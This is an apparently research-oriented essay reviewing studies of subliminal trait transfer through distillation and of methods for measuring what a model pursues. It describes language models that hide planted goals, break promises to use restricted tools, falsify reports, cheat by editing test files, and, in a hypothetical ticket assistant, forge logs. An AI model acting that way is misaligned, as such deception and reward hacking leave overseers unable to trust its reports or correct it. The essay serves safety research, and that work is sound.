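Transfer was weak when both checkpoints came before a certain point, which varied between models, and strong when both came after it. The teachers were not the obstacle in any simple sense, because even early ones had learned their assigned preference almost perfectly. The strength of the transfer followed a simple formula:

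$$M_{ts}\approx a_t\,b_s+c\,e^{-|t-s|/L}.$$

Here $M_{ts}$ is the student's gain when checkpoint $t$ teaches checkpoint $s$. The factor $a_t$ measures how well the teacher's checkpoint passes on a preference, and $b_s$ measures how readily the student's checkpoint picks one up. The last term adds a bonus of size $c$ that shrinks over a distance $L$ as the checkpoints get further apart. This formula accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in the Pythia grids, and 90% to 97% when predicting combinations that Tang and colleagues had held back. It also worked well in three of four OLMo models.

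How well a checkpoint teaches and how readily it learns don't rise together. For example, the Pythia checkpoint at 85,000 steps was a better teacher than student. Because the two factors multiply, a very poor learner picks up little even from a very effective teacher, provided the closeness bonus is small.

The grading experiments went back to much earlier checkpoints. In all 33 grids, a student at 2,000 steps picked up almost nothing from teachers at 8,000 steps or later. Students at 4,000 steps had begun to pick up preferences. A 2,000-step teacher did pass its preference to later students.

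Each Pythia step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so the resistant student had seen about 4.2 billion tokens and the susceptible one about 8.4 billion. Bansal and colleagues' model first became able to learn some grade-school maths after about 4 billion tokens, so a checkpoint seems to become teachable at roughly the same point in training as it starts to pick up hidden preferences.

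The comparison is very rough because Bansal and colleagues' model had six times as many weights as Pythia, and a fifth of its training text was mathematics, while Pythia learned from a general mixture. Either threshold could be much higher or lower in a different model.

Students trained on a teacher's number lists, as they would be on its written solutions, became susceptible to its traits much later in pretraining than students trained on its probabilities. The main Pythia model still picked up little from its teacher at 85,000 steps, or 178 billion tokens. Training an early checkpoint on a teacher's text might therefore be safer than training it on the teacher's probabilities. But the teachers were also prepared differently in the two sets of experiments, so the difference in timing may not come from the form of the training data.

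The 2,000-step student may also have resisted the teacher's traits because it was still poor at learning preferences in general. Checkpoints that early had trouble acquiring a preference for bears even from documents that stated it openly. Such a model may not have many stable preferences of its own, in which case it would be free of the teacher's traits but have no goals to reveal. And if long plans can be taught only late in pretraining or after midtraining, as seems likely, the students that matter most are well past the resistant stage.

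### What carries the trait

Researchers disagree about how subliminal learning works, and the answer affects how much it should worry experimenters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) attributes it to low-rank adapters (LoRA), a common shortcut in fine-tuning. Researchers freeze the model's original weights and train only the adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The rank is the width of the thin matrices, and it limits how complicated the addition can be.

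In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed best from teacher to student with a rank-8 adapter, and one for eagles with a rank-64 adapter. Both effects faded at higher ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They suggest that, at certain ranks, the adapter can match the teacher's numbers only by changing something that also affects the student's favourite animal, while a student with more trainable parameters can match them without this side effect.

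The preference also depended heavily on the system prompt. A student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied this transfer using steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that changes the model's behaviour when added during a run. They found that telling a teacher to love an animal had much the same effect as adding one such vector, and that the student learned a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the preference barely passed to the student. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

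This account also predicts which traits will transfer. For four animals, including giraffes, adding the vector to the untrained model never produced the preference, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates subliminal learning in eight new kinds of task, and transfer is also uneven there. Students trained on summaries almost always picked up a preference for whales but never picked up one for giraffes.

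Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia, the frequency of each number in the teacher's lists can account for much of the transfer. They built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers, but the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo they produced only 5% to 36%, and earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling a teacher's numbers destroyed most of the effect. The signal may therefore be in number frequencies in some models and in longer patterns in others.

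Tang and colleagues' other experiments contradict the strongest claims on each side. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimiser, a training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Tang and colleagues produced it with plain gradient descent once they raised the learning rate several hundredfold. They also produced it with the same method while training all the weights, so it can't be purely an artefact of adapters. However, these students became considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

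Nief and colleagues' result still has some practical relevance. Teaching an early checkpoint to reason would probably mean training all its weights with an adaptive optimiser, and Tang and colleagues found no transfer in that setting at any of eight learning rates. But they used only 10,000 number lists. They cite an experiment by Lawrence Feng in which full fine-tuning did transfer a preference, though only with far more data. A planning curriculum could easily contain that much data, so the trait might still transfer.

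The accounts are partly compatible. Frequencies describe where the signal is in the data, a steering vector describes what the student learns from it, and the adapter's rank affects how easily the student learns that instead of something else. None has been seriously tested on long agent records.

### When the text has a meaning of its own

Planning records contain words, so a trait can pass through them in more ways than through a list of numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a Gemma model wrote short answers to everyday requests that were meant to express a love of a subject such as Catholicism, New York or Stalin. The researchers removed every answer that a keyword filter or a judge model connected with the subject. Student models from the Qwen and OLMo families still came to favour the subject after training on the remaining answers.

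Some of this transfer probably came from associations that people would recognise. For example, the New York answers favoured public transport, and the Stalin answers often included talk of "forging ahead". One commenter wanted to reserve "subliminal learning" for signals that only a related model can detect, since a good enough monitor might find the others. Under either definition, the result matters for the proposed test because it shows that choosing a teacher from another model family doesn't prevent leakage through ordinary prose.

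Students also picked up traits that were close to the teacher's but not the same. With stricter filtering, data from a teacher that loved Catholicism often produced students that preferred Eastern Orthodoxy, and data from a teacher that admired Stalin produced students that preferred Lenin. A goal might also change slightly as it passes from teacher to student. For example, if the teacher's goal is to close tickets and the student's is to please the person who opened them, the student's goal could look like one it developed independently.

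### Misalignment when the student writes the text

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that letting the student write while the teacher grades each token is no safer than imitation, even though the student never copies anything the teacher wrote.

Each Llama-3.1-8B teacher became misaligned through training on one kind of bad answer, such as bad medical advice. The student was the original, aligned model. It learned from a teacher in one of three ways, using either everyday requests or maths problems. For the everyday requests, a filter removed misaligned answers from the teacher's text. The table shows how often the students then gave coherent but misaligned answers to medical and sports questions. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

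| Training method | Everyday requests | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Student imitates the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Student matches the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Student writes and the teacher grades | 67.2% | 24.5% |

With everyday requests, students picked up more misalignment from being graded by the teacher than from imitating it. Discarding the student's misaligned answers before each update left the misalignment rate about the same, so the cause doesn't seem to be the teacher encouraging occasional harmful answers.

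Training on maths passed on much less of the teacher's behaviour, even though each round used 7,500 maths examples and only 1,200 everyday ones. The everyday requests included advice and criticism, as the test questions did, so they gave the teacher's bad habits more chance to affect its probabilities. But 24.5% is still well above the original rate. When Askin and colleagues took the solutions from the maths dataset and used the teacher only for its probabilities, the rate was still 21.8%.

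The original model is a fair baseline for the grading method because, if it had graded its own copy, the two would have agreed on every token and the student would have learned nothing. Most of the increase must therefore come from whatever made the misaligned teacher different.

Askin and colleagues also had one misaligned model write the answers and another, acting as the teacher, grade them. The student's misbehaviour followed the grader's pattern. They conclude that the teacher determines what kind of misalignment the student acquires and the data determines how much. Cleaning the text while keeping a misaligned grader therefore leaves the main source of misalignment in place.

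### Whether a favourite animal is anything like a goal

A favourite animal is a minor trait for a student to share with its teacher. Researchers usually measure it with a question that invites the answer, and the student never has to give anything up for its preference or overcome an obstacle to pursue it. Cloud and colleagues themselves call such traits simplistic. A preference for wolves that mostly disappears when the system prompt changes would fail any reasonable test for a goal.

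Misalignment is closer to a goal, but the main evidence that it transfers also comes from answers to questions. Dang and colleagues tested actions instead, using a teacher with a habit of deleting files, which could destroy real files in a simulated system. The habit passed less reliably between model families than within one. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, the average rate at which students chose deletion as their first action rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three students deleted less often than the original model.

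In a test of a more complex trait, one teacher learned to be destructive mainly when a certain phrase appeared in the task, and its students inherited none of this behavior. The teacher had seen only half as many destructive examples as usual, so its habit may have been too weak to pass on. The result would also fit the steering-vector account, since a single constant push represents a conditional rule poorly. A goal such as "tell the truth unless a lie would close the ticket" is also conditional, and no one has shown such a goal passing through unrelated data.

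But the proposed test can give a wrong answer even if only part of a goal leaks from the teacher. If training on the teacher's maths solutions gave the ticket assistant just a slight preference for "closed" over "open", its new planning ability could lead it to find the right log and forge a result. To an evaluator, this would look like a goal of the original checkpoint, even though both the preference and the planning ability came from the teacher.

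## Passing on the skill without the disposition, and the reverse

An experimenter who wants to teach a checkpoint only to plan needs a way to avoid passing on the teacher's preferences too. In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research analysed a similar problem, in which a developer suspects that its most powerful model is seriously misaligned. He asks whether the developer could get that model's abilities without the misalignment by training a weaker, trusted model on the powerful model's records. In the central case, the weaker model is the base model that the powerful one started from, and the records cover what the powerful one learned in RL.

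Greenblatt assumes that this base model isn't coherently misaligned, which seems reasonable for base models not much more capable than today's. The proposed test is meant to find the base model's dispositions, so it can't rely on assumptions about them. But it also has to keep the teacher's dispositions out of the base model.

### Why copying is cheap, and what it might leave behind

Distillation on the teacher's probabilities corrects the model on every token, while in RL the model may write thousands of tokens and be scored only on its final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that one form of distillation on student-written text matched RL on reasoning with 7 to 10 times fewer updates and 50 to 100 times less compute.

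Greenblatt expects skills learned in pretraining to take more compute to copy. For example, it is unclear whether distillation could produce a base model as good as GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the original compute. The low compute estimates therefore apply mainly to a pre-RL checkpoint. An early pretraining checkpoint also lacks much of what it would have learned in the rest of pretraining.

Developers may be able to pass on the skill without the bad tendencies, mainly because they can choose what the early checkpoint is trained on. When they first train a capable model, they have to use whatever tasks make it capable, even if some of those tasks reward cheating. They may be unable to discard the attempts that cheat, because these can be a large share of the total and still teach the model something useful. RL would also tend to find the kinds of cheating that a filter misses. Once they have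 the capable model, however, developers can have it write records of any task they like and keep only those without cheating.

The ticket assistant's teacher might have learned to plan partly by tampering with logs. The experimenter could ask the teacher to plan deliveries and repair spreadsheets instead, and discard any record in which it cheats. The student would then train on many examples of planning and none of tampering.

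Greenblatt also suggests choosing records with little information about AI, to produce a capable model that knows little about it. This would suit the proposed test, though the student might still infer some of the missing knowledge from how the teacher approaches its tasks.

This plan can fail even if every record is clean. The records contain a lot of information about the model that wrote them, so training on them may rebuild a similar internal structure in the student, along with the misalignment. Suppose the teacher slightly favours the step that finishes the job sooner when several next steps are equally sensible. The student has to predict those choices, and it may do so by favouring speed too. Greenblatt raises a worse possibility, that training any sufficiently capable model to perform well tends to produce a schemer, in which case choosing different records would not help.

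Distillation takes little compute, so an experimenter can repeat it with some of the records removed and see whether a behaviour changes. If the student no longer forges logs when trained without the records in which the teacher ran into an obstacle, those records probably contributed to the forgeries.

### Teaching maths without the favourite animal

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, compared several ways to teach a skill while limiting how much of the teacher's disposition is passed on with it. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that is good at maths, and a system prompt told it to love owls, wolves or elephants. The student was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The training prompts were 40% Olympiad maths problems and 60% everyday chat requests, because maths alone did not pass on much of the preference. A keyword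 filter and a judge model removed every answer that referred to the animal.

The table shows how often the student named the teacher's animal as its favourite, averaged over the three animals, and how many olympiad problems it solved. The test included only problems that the teacher had solved.

| Lessons | Named the animal | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 40% |
| 16,000 examples, once each | 34% | 77% |
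| 1,000 examples, 16 times each | 2% | about 77% |
| 16,000 examples, requests paraphrased | 22% | 78% |
| 16,000 examples, answers paraphrased in sections | 11% | 73% |
| 16,000 examples, answers paraphrased whole | 5% | 53% |

About 6 points of the accuracy gain came from learning the required answer format, but every version of the lessons taught that equally well.

Repeating a small set of examples worked best, with the same amount of training as in the ordinary run. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a student that sees the same examples many times memorises their wording instead of picking up the faint signal they share. They are unsure whether this would work for anything more complex than a favourite animal. Repetition may also be a poor way to teach planning, if the student memorises particular plans. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, student models learned much more maths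 from many solutions per problem than from one. But Kopiczko and colleagues taught a weak agent some skills with only 270 records.

Paraphrasing the answers removed much of the preference, but it also removed some of the reasoning that made the teacher good at maths. The losses were greatest when the student rewrote each answer in one go, because it often shortened the long ones. The student was a competent 70-billion-parameter model, but an early checkpoint couldn't paraphrase the answers itself. Another model would have to do it, and that model's preferences might also pass to the checkpoint.

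Prasanna and colleagues also replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the teacher's answers with the student's own. This reduced both the preference and the maths gains, and the trade-off was no better than with the teacher's answers alone. Mixing in the student's answers would probably work worse for an early checkpoint, whose own answers are mostly poor.

The remaining method, inoculation prompting, puts an instruction such as "You love owls" in the student's system prompt during training and removes it afterwards. The aim is for the student to learn the preference as a response to the prompt rather than as a default. Prasanna and colleagues tried six prompts, from meaningless Latin to an explicit statement of the preference. The maths gains stayed about the same, while leakage fell as the prompt described the preference more precisely.

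Inoculation is therefore the only one of these methods that requires the experimenter to know the trait in advance. In the proposed test, an experimenter worried that the teacher values closing tickets could say so in the prompt, but the student would still pick up a preference nobody had thought of. The prompt may also have no effect on a raw pretraining checkpoint, which has not learned to follow instructions. Repetition, paraphrasing and mixing can be used without knowing the trait, but Prasanna and colleagues could tell that these methods worked only by asking about the animal.

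### Finding a trait that nobody has named

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes a way to find an unknown trait by comparing what a student learns from different tasks. One teacher writes lessons on tasks such as maths, news summaries and lists of colours, and each set of lessons trains a separate copy of the same checkpoint. If the teacher has a trait that leaks into everything it writes, all the copies should pick it up to about the same degree, while how much they learn of each skill should depend on the task.

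Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in the weights after training on task $j$, $\bar\Delta$ the average change, and $S$ the matrix that describes how the changes vary around that average. The estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks the average change most in the directions where the change varies most between tasks. Suppose three copies move by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction and by 2, 5 and 8 along a skill's direction, with the two directions at right angles. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the skill dominates. The variances are 0.02 and 6. Because the movements are uncorrelated, the formula divides each average by its variance, which gives 50 for the trait and 0.83 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely along the trait's direction.

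In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, subtracting the right amount of this direction removed an animal preference without harming performance on the task. Subtracting several times that amount made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An experimenter could therefore discover the trait without first guessing which questions would reveal it.

This method suits the proposed test unusually well because it examines only what training added. A preference that the checkpoint already had is not part of $\Delta_j$, so it shouldn't show up as a leak. The method might also detect a created goal, such as always finishing tasks, if every set of lessons teaches it. But it returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, and if every set of lessons uses planning to the same degree, that direction could be the planning skill itself. The method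 has been tested only on animal preferences in one model trained with adapters, not on goals or agent records.

### Making a student disclose its teacher's trait

Prasanna and colleagues also investigated the opposite use of distillation, in which they want the student to learn the teacher's disposition. A capable misaligned model might behave well in an audit, but a weaker student that picks up its misalignment may be worse at hiding it. If the student picks up only the teacher's abilities, the developer gets a more capable model that it can still trust. The researchers call this argument the "distillation double bind", but they did not test it as a whole because no available model reliably evades audits by reasoning about them.

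Prasanna and colleagues used 14 models with planted traits as teachers. Earlier researchers had made these models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct through synthetic document fine-tuning, then trained them to deny the traits. Prasanna and colleagues had each teacher answer ordinary chat requests, then trained a copy of the original Llama model on the teacher's probabilities for those answers. They asked the teachers and students 50 questions, such as what made them different from other AI assistants. The table shows how often the answers disclosed the trait under three system prompts.

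| System prompt | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only the model's name | 4% | 16% |
| Says it has a secret goal and should be open about it | 7% | 40% |
| Tells it to state its goal plainly and never deny having one | 22% | 65% |

The student figures come from the best of 35 checkpoints for each trait, which gives the students an advantage. But simulating the same advantage for the teachers raised their highest rate only from 22% to 26%.

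The most demanding prompt might also make any model invent a goal. To check this, Prasanna and colleagues trained a student on answers from a teacher with no planted trait. For 12 of the 14 traits, at most 1.5% of the student's answers matched the trait. For the other two, which involved emotional attachment and self-promotion, the rate was 16.5%. When pressed to name a goal, both this student and the untrained model tended to make one up about keeping users engaged.

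The teachers' answers sometimes displayed the trait openly, so the students might have learned it from those answers. A judge model flagged such answers, which made up from about 0.01% to over 80% of the training examples, depending on the trait. Removing them did not significantly change how often the students disclosed the trait. The students in this comparison learned only from the text, because the teacher's probabilities might have revealed what the filter had removed.

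One trait was becoming more excitable as a conversation goes on, which single replies can't show. Students of the teacher with this trait still disclosed it in more than 80% of answers under the most demanding prompt, compared with 22.5% for the teacher. So the students learned something about the traits that the training replies did not show.

For some traits, disclosure rose during training and then fell. Prasanna and colleagues think these students learned about the trait quickly and learned to conceal it more slowly. In 2025, Greenblatt had predicted a similar opportunity, a period when a student already understands what is wrong with its lessons but is not yet misaligned enough to lie about it. An evaluator who tests only the last student checkpoint could miss this period.

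The students revealed the subject of a trait more reliably than its details. When another model that didn't know the traits read three answers at a time under the most demanding prompt, it identified at least the right subject in 78% of attempts for students and 38% for teachers. But with 50 answers, it identified the exact behaviour more often for teachers (62%) than for students (49%).

The method worked poorly with an unrelated student, a Llama model with 8 billion weights. After learning from the same data, it disclosed the traits in only 18% of answers under the most demanding prompt, less often than the teachers did. This student was also much smaller, so its different starting weights may not fully explain the result. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which shares the teachers' pretraining but not their later training, reached 63%.

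Students also disclosed little when a different training method had taught the teachers to conceal their traits. The teachers disclosed their traits in 0.3% of answers and the students in 7%. Prasanna and colleagues think this training had damaged the teachers' knowledge of their own traits, though it may only have taught them to conceal the traits more strongly. A student that can describe a trait also may not act on it. For example, a ticket assistant might say it values closing tickets above honesty but still report every failed test.

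### One student, two readings

Given these results, Prasanna and colleagues recommend distilling a suspect model into its own pre-RL checkpoint. The proposed test could use the same teacher and student. If the student forges the log, they would treat the forgery as evidence about the teacher, while someone running the proposed test would treat it as evidence about the checkpoint.

This ambiguity hardly arose in their experiments, because they knew which trait each teacher had and could ask the original Llama model the same questions. The unmodified ticket assistant can't be used for such a comparison, because it can't plan a forgery.

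Varying both the teacher and the checkpoint would help show which one a difference in behavior comes from. Suppose researchers train two checkpoints from different lineages, A and B, with each of two teachers, and all four students pass the competence check. If both students made from A forge the log in 40% of runs and both made from B in 10%, the difference probably comes from the checkpoints. If instead both students of one teacher forge it in 40% of runs and both students of the other in 10%, the difference probably comes from the teachers.

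In a third possible pattern, only the student made from A by the first teacher forges often. This result would be harder to interpret. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that hidden transfer was stronger for an ability the student already had, and suggests that subliminal learning may amplify behaviour already present in a model. The first teacher could have strengthened a weak preference for closing tickets that A had and B lacked. The goal would then come from both A and the teacher, so attributing it to either alone would be misleading.

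If A acquired its preference early in pretraining, a teacher descended from A may still have it. The student's forgery would then be evidence about both models, but the researchers couldn't tell whether A's own preference was strong enough to cause it without the teacher's influence. At least one teacher should therefore be unrelated to the checkpoint.

The two uses of distillation also call for opposite choices. Students disclosed more when they learned from the teacher's probabilities than from its text, and when the requests were more open-ended. They seemed to pick up less of the hidden trait when they had fewer unique examples. A researcher who wants to expose a teacher should therefore use probabilities and a wide range of open-ended requests. One who wants to study the checkpoint should use text alone, narrow tasks and a small set of repeated examples, as long as the student still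 learns to plan.

### What each kind of teacher costs

The option that takes the least compute is a teacher that developers made by training the student further. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a model with RL on maths, instruction-following and agent tasks, then distilled them back into the starting model. Across four models of up to 8 billion weights, training the student to imitate the teachers' successful answers recovered about 95% to 99% of the teachers' gains. For the largest model, this took 18 to 26 GPU-hours. Having the student write answers and the teachers grade them took 383 to 416 GPU-hours and recovered about the same share. Neither figure includes training the teachers or generating their answers.

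In the largest model, every method changed the size of the attention weights by less than 0.7%. Even a change this small may leave room for a change of disposition, since the same students' answers became up to 29% shorter on one group of tasks and up to 67% longer on another.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar procedure in a model with 309 billion weights. Its developers trained specialist teachers and distilled them into a student that had been through SFT. On SWE-bench Verified, the student's score rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, close to the best teacher's 74.2%. One specialism was safety, so the developers wanted the student to learn some of its teachers' dispositions as well as their skills.

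A same-lineage teacher is therefore efficient and effective, but it also seems the most likely to pass on complex traits. An unrelated teacher reduces that risk without removing it: the Llama student that came to name its teacher's animal 34% of the time had learned from a Qwen model. Askin and colleagues found that the teacher determines which kind of misalignment a student acquires, which is another reason to choose a teacher whose behaviour is well understood.

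An unrelated teacher may also change more of what the student already had. Xie and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights to imitate either versions of itself or larger Qwen3 models, which had different starting weights. In both cases, the student recovered 98% to 99% of its teachers' gains on agent tasks. But its average score on other tasks fell by 5.4 points when it imitated versions of itself and by 14.8 points when it imitated the larger models. When the student wrote the text and the larger models graded it, its score fell by only 3.3 points, but it recovered just 73% of their gains. A student whose score on other tasks falls by 14.8 points may also have lost some of its original dispositions.

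Training a model broadly on an unrelated teacher's output can also take a lot of data. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used 77.4 billion tokens of its model's output to improve an existing 9-billion-weight Qwen model at coding, general, visual and cybersecurity tasks. The student learned to predict 27.2 billion of those tokens, and the rest served as context. By comparison, Bansal and colleagues pretrained their model on only 50 billion tokens in total. An early checkpoint trained on as much data as the Qwen student would hardly be early any more. A test needs much narrower skills, so teaching them should take far less data.

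RL with no teacher removes the risk of copying but takes more compute. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two approaches from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. RL took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6% on the 2024 AIME, while distillation took 1,800 and reached 74.4%. Distillation also increased the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while RL left it unchanged.

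RL can also fail on checkpoints from early in pretraining, and its rewards can create the preference that the test is meant to detect. To reduce the second risk, the experimenter could reward correct predictions about what a command will do, which would teach part of planning without rewarding the model for closing a ticket.

It makes sense to start with a short set of text lessons from an unrelated teacher, and to repeat the test with a second unrelated teacher if the student forges the log. RL is worth the effort mainly when students of both teachers forge the log, because the teachers may share a habit of finishing tasks by any means.

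## Measuring what the trained checkpoint pursues

Language models are poor at predicting their own behaviour, so asking a student what it pursues is the easiest method but an unreliable one. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) scored how well models' answers about themselves matched what they did. A model's own answers scored +0.24, while other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better, at +0.35. Models seem to be describing AI systems in general. They also report lower rates of harmful behaviour when a question names them than when it asks about a generic AI agent. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for several traits, a model's stronger endorsement of a statement went with less of the matching behaviour.

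The student's written reasoning is better evidence, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives two reasons not to rely on it. A model can act on a belief without writing it down, and its reasoning often doesn't correspond clearly to its final action. The student may also have copied its teacher's way of talking, so "I need to get this ticket closed" could just be a phrase from the records.

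Actions are more informative, but only when the possible goals would lead to different actions. A student that values honesty and a student that wants a good grade will both report the failed test if they expect the evaluator to reward honesty. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues' study, a model decides to do what users want because it thinks graders will reward that, but its answer alone would suggest that it cared about the users.

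The student also shouldn't be able to avoid the choice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that when models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in concrete scenarios, many consistently did, and their choices then had almost no relationship with their stated values. The ticket test should therefore end with the ticket either closed or open. Letting the student pass the ticket to a colleague would be realistic, but the student might do so every time.

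Even a clear preference may be one that many models share. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 leading models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that all 20 had similar preferences. So if a student keeps its preference when the experimenter changes the teacher, the reason may be that both teachers had it. To rule this out, the experimenter needs teachers with opposite preferences, and usually has to give them those preferences deliberately.

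### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether a model does what its grader rewards or what its users and developers want. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work, for example during RL. They call following the grader "reward-seeking". A reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its users and developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed too.

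The experiment started with coding choices that have no right answer, such as whether to build a Python list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer loop. Synthetic document fine-tuning then gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about who prefers which style. One copy trained on articles, memos and textbooks from an invented world where the grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. The other trained on documents that describe the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, with prompts that mentioned neither preference.

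Let $G$ be the grader, $D$ the other authority, $f$ the use of comprehensions and $\neg f$ the use of loops. $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the share of answers with comprehensions from the copy that believes the grader wants comprehensions and the other authority wants loops. The measure, which the researchers call the "grader gap" in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), is

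$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

If the model always follows the grader, it uses comprehensions in the first copy and loops in the second, so the gap is 1. If it always follows the other authority, the gap is −1. A model that prefers comprehensions regardless of either authority uses them in both copies, so its gap is 0.

The raw gap is compressed when a model makes one of the choices almost always or almost never. To compare results across tasks, Højmark and colleagues therefore converted each rate $R$ to its log-odds, $\ln(R/(1-R))$, before subtracting. On this scale, rises from 50% to 73% and from 90% to 96% are both about 1.0.

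The documents for each authority contained about 10 million tokens. They described what the authority rewards but never showed a model complying, because the copies might have imitated that model regardless of what anyone rewarded.

An earlier version of the method described only one authority at a time, and it failed. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU law that favours comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and used comprehensions. Models trained to please different authorities all shifted by about the same amount, whichever authority the documents described. Putting two authorities in conflict prevents this inference because the documents specify what each one wants.

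The researchers could have stated the preferences in the prompt with much less work, but a capable model may treat an odd claim there as false, or identify it as a test and do what it predicts the evaluator hopes to see.

### The o3 checkpoints and the broken promise

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 RL run without safety training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style, every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented EU law), and both directions of each belief. In all three pairings that included the grader, the gap in its favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

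They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In Broken Promises Coding, the model needs a restricted tool to finish its task, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each copy of the model broke its promise.

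| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents. Telling it that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed little, perhaps because it already assumed so, but it kept its promise most of the time when told that the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both beliefs lowered the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, regardless of which belief about the grader they taught. An evaluator who had trained only one copy of the early checkpoint could have mistaken this side effect for an effect of the belief itself.

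The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report. In both tests, the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded.

A larger gap might also mean that the late checkpoint was better at using the documents. All four checkpoints remembered the documents about equally well when asked directly, but the later ones mentioned them more often while working. On ten of the coding tests, the late checkpoint mentioned them in about 11% of its longest reasoning traces, and the early one in about 1%. Højmark and colleagues repeated the coding-style analysis using only answers where the checkpoint correctly recalled the documents in its reasoning, and the grader gap still grew. But very few of the early checkpoint's answers qualified, at most 1.1% on any of those ten tests.

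This problem would be worse for a distilled student. Training in reasoning would probably make it recall the documents more often during a task, so its gap could be larger than the undistilled checkpoint's even if its preferences hadn't changed.

### Checking the method on models with known dispositions

To test whether the gap identifies the right authority, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each copy, they had the original model act for that authority in workspaces full of conflicting requests, and kept the runs in which it did what the authority wanted. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the authority looked like its own aim, and fine-tuned the copy on the result.

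On short Python tasks, all three models favoured the authority they had learned to please. The grader-pleasing model, for example, favoured the grader by 81 points when the documents set the grader against users. The method did less well with the user-pleasing model, which slightly favoured the grader over users on the other three coding tests. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training moved it towards users on every test, though not always far enough to reverse the lean. The method detected this change, but someone without the original model for comparison would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

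Two models that Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks provided a more independent check. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheats, and from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately reported that Kimi learned to cheat less thoroughly than gpt-oss-120b did.

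### What a distilled student would need

Højmark and colleagues used the documents to add beliefs to o3 checkpoints. They did not transplant skills, so each checkpoint had only the abilities it gained from its own training. Even the earliest checkpoint was partway through RL, which is later in training than any student in the proposed test.

The method assumes that the model already has a concept of each authority in the documents. A checkpoint from partway through pretraining may have only a vague concept of a grader. An early checkpoint is attractive because it has learned little about graders, and training it on 10 million tokens about them would remove that advantage. The documents could instead describe how the ticket system works.

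One copy of the student would learn that the system closes a ticket when the log shows a pass and leaves it open when the report admits a failure. The other would learn that the system closes tickets with an honest failure report and leaves open any ticket with an edited log. A student that cares most about closing tickets should edit the log to show a pass in the first case and report honestly in the second. One that cares most about honesty should report honestly in both, and one with a habit of editing logs should edit them in both. Of the three, only the student that cares most about closing tickets would edit logs much more often in the first copy than in the second.

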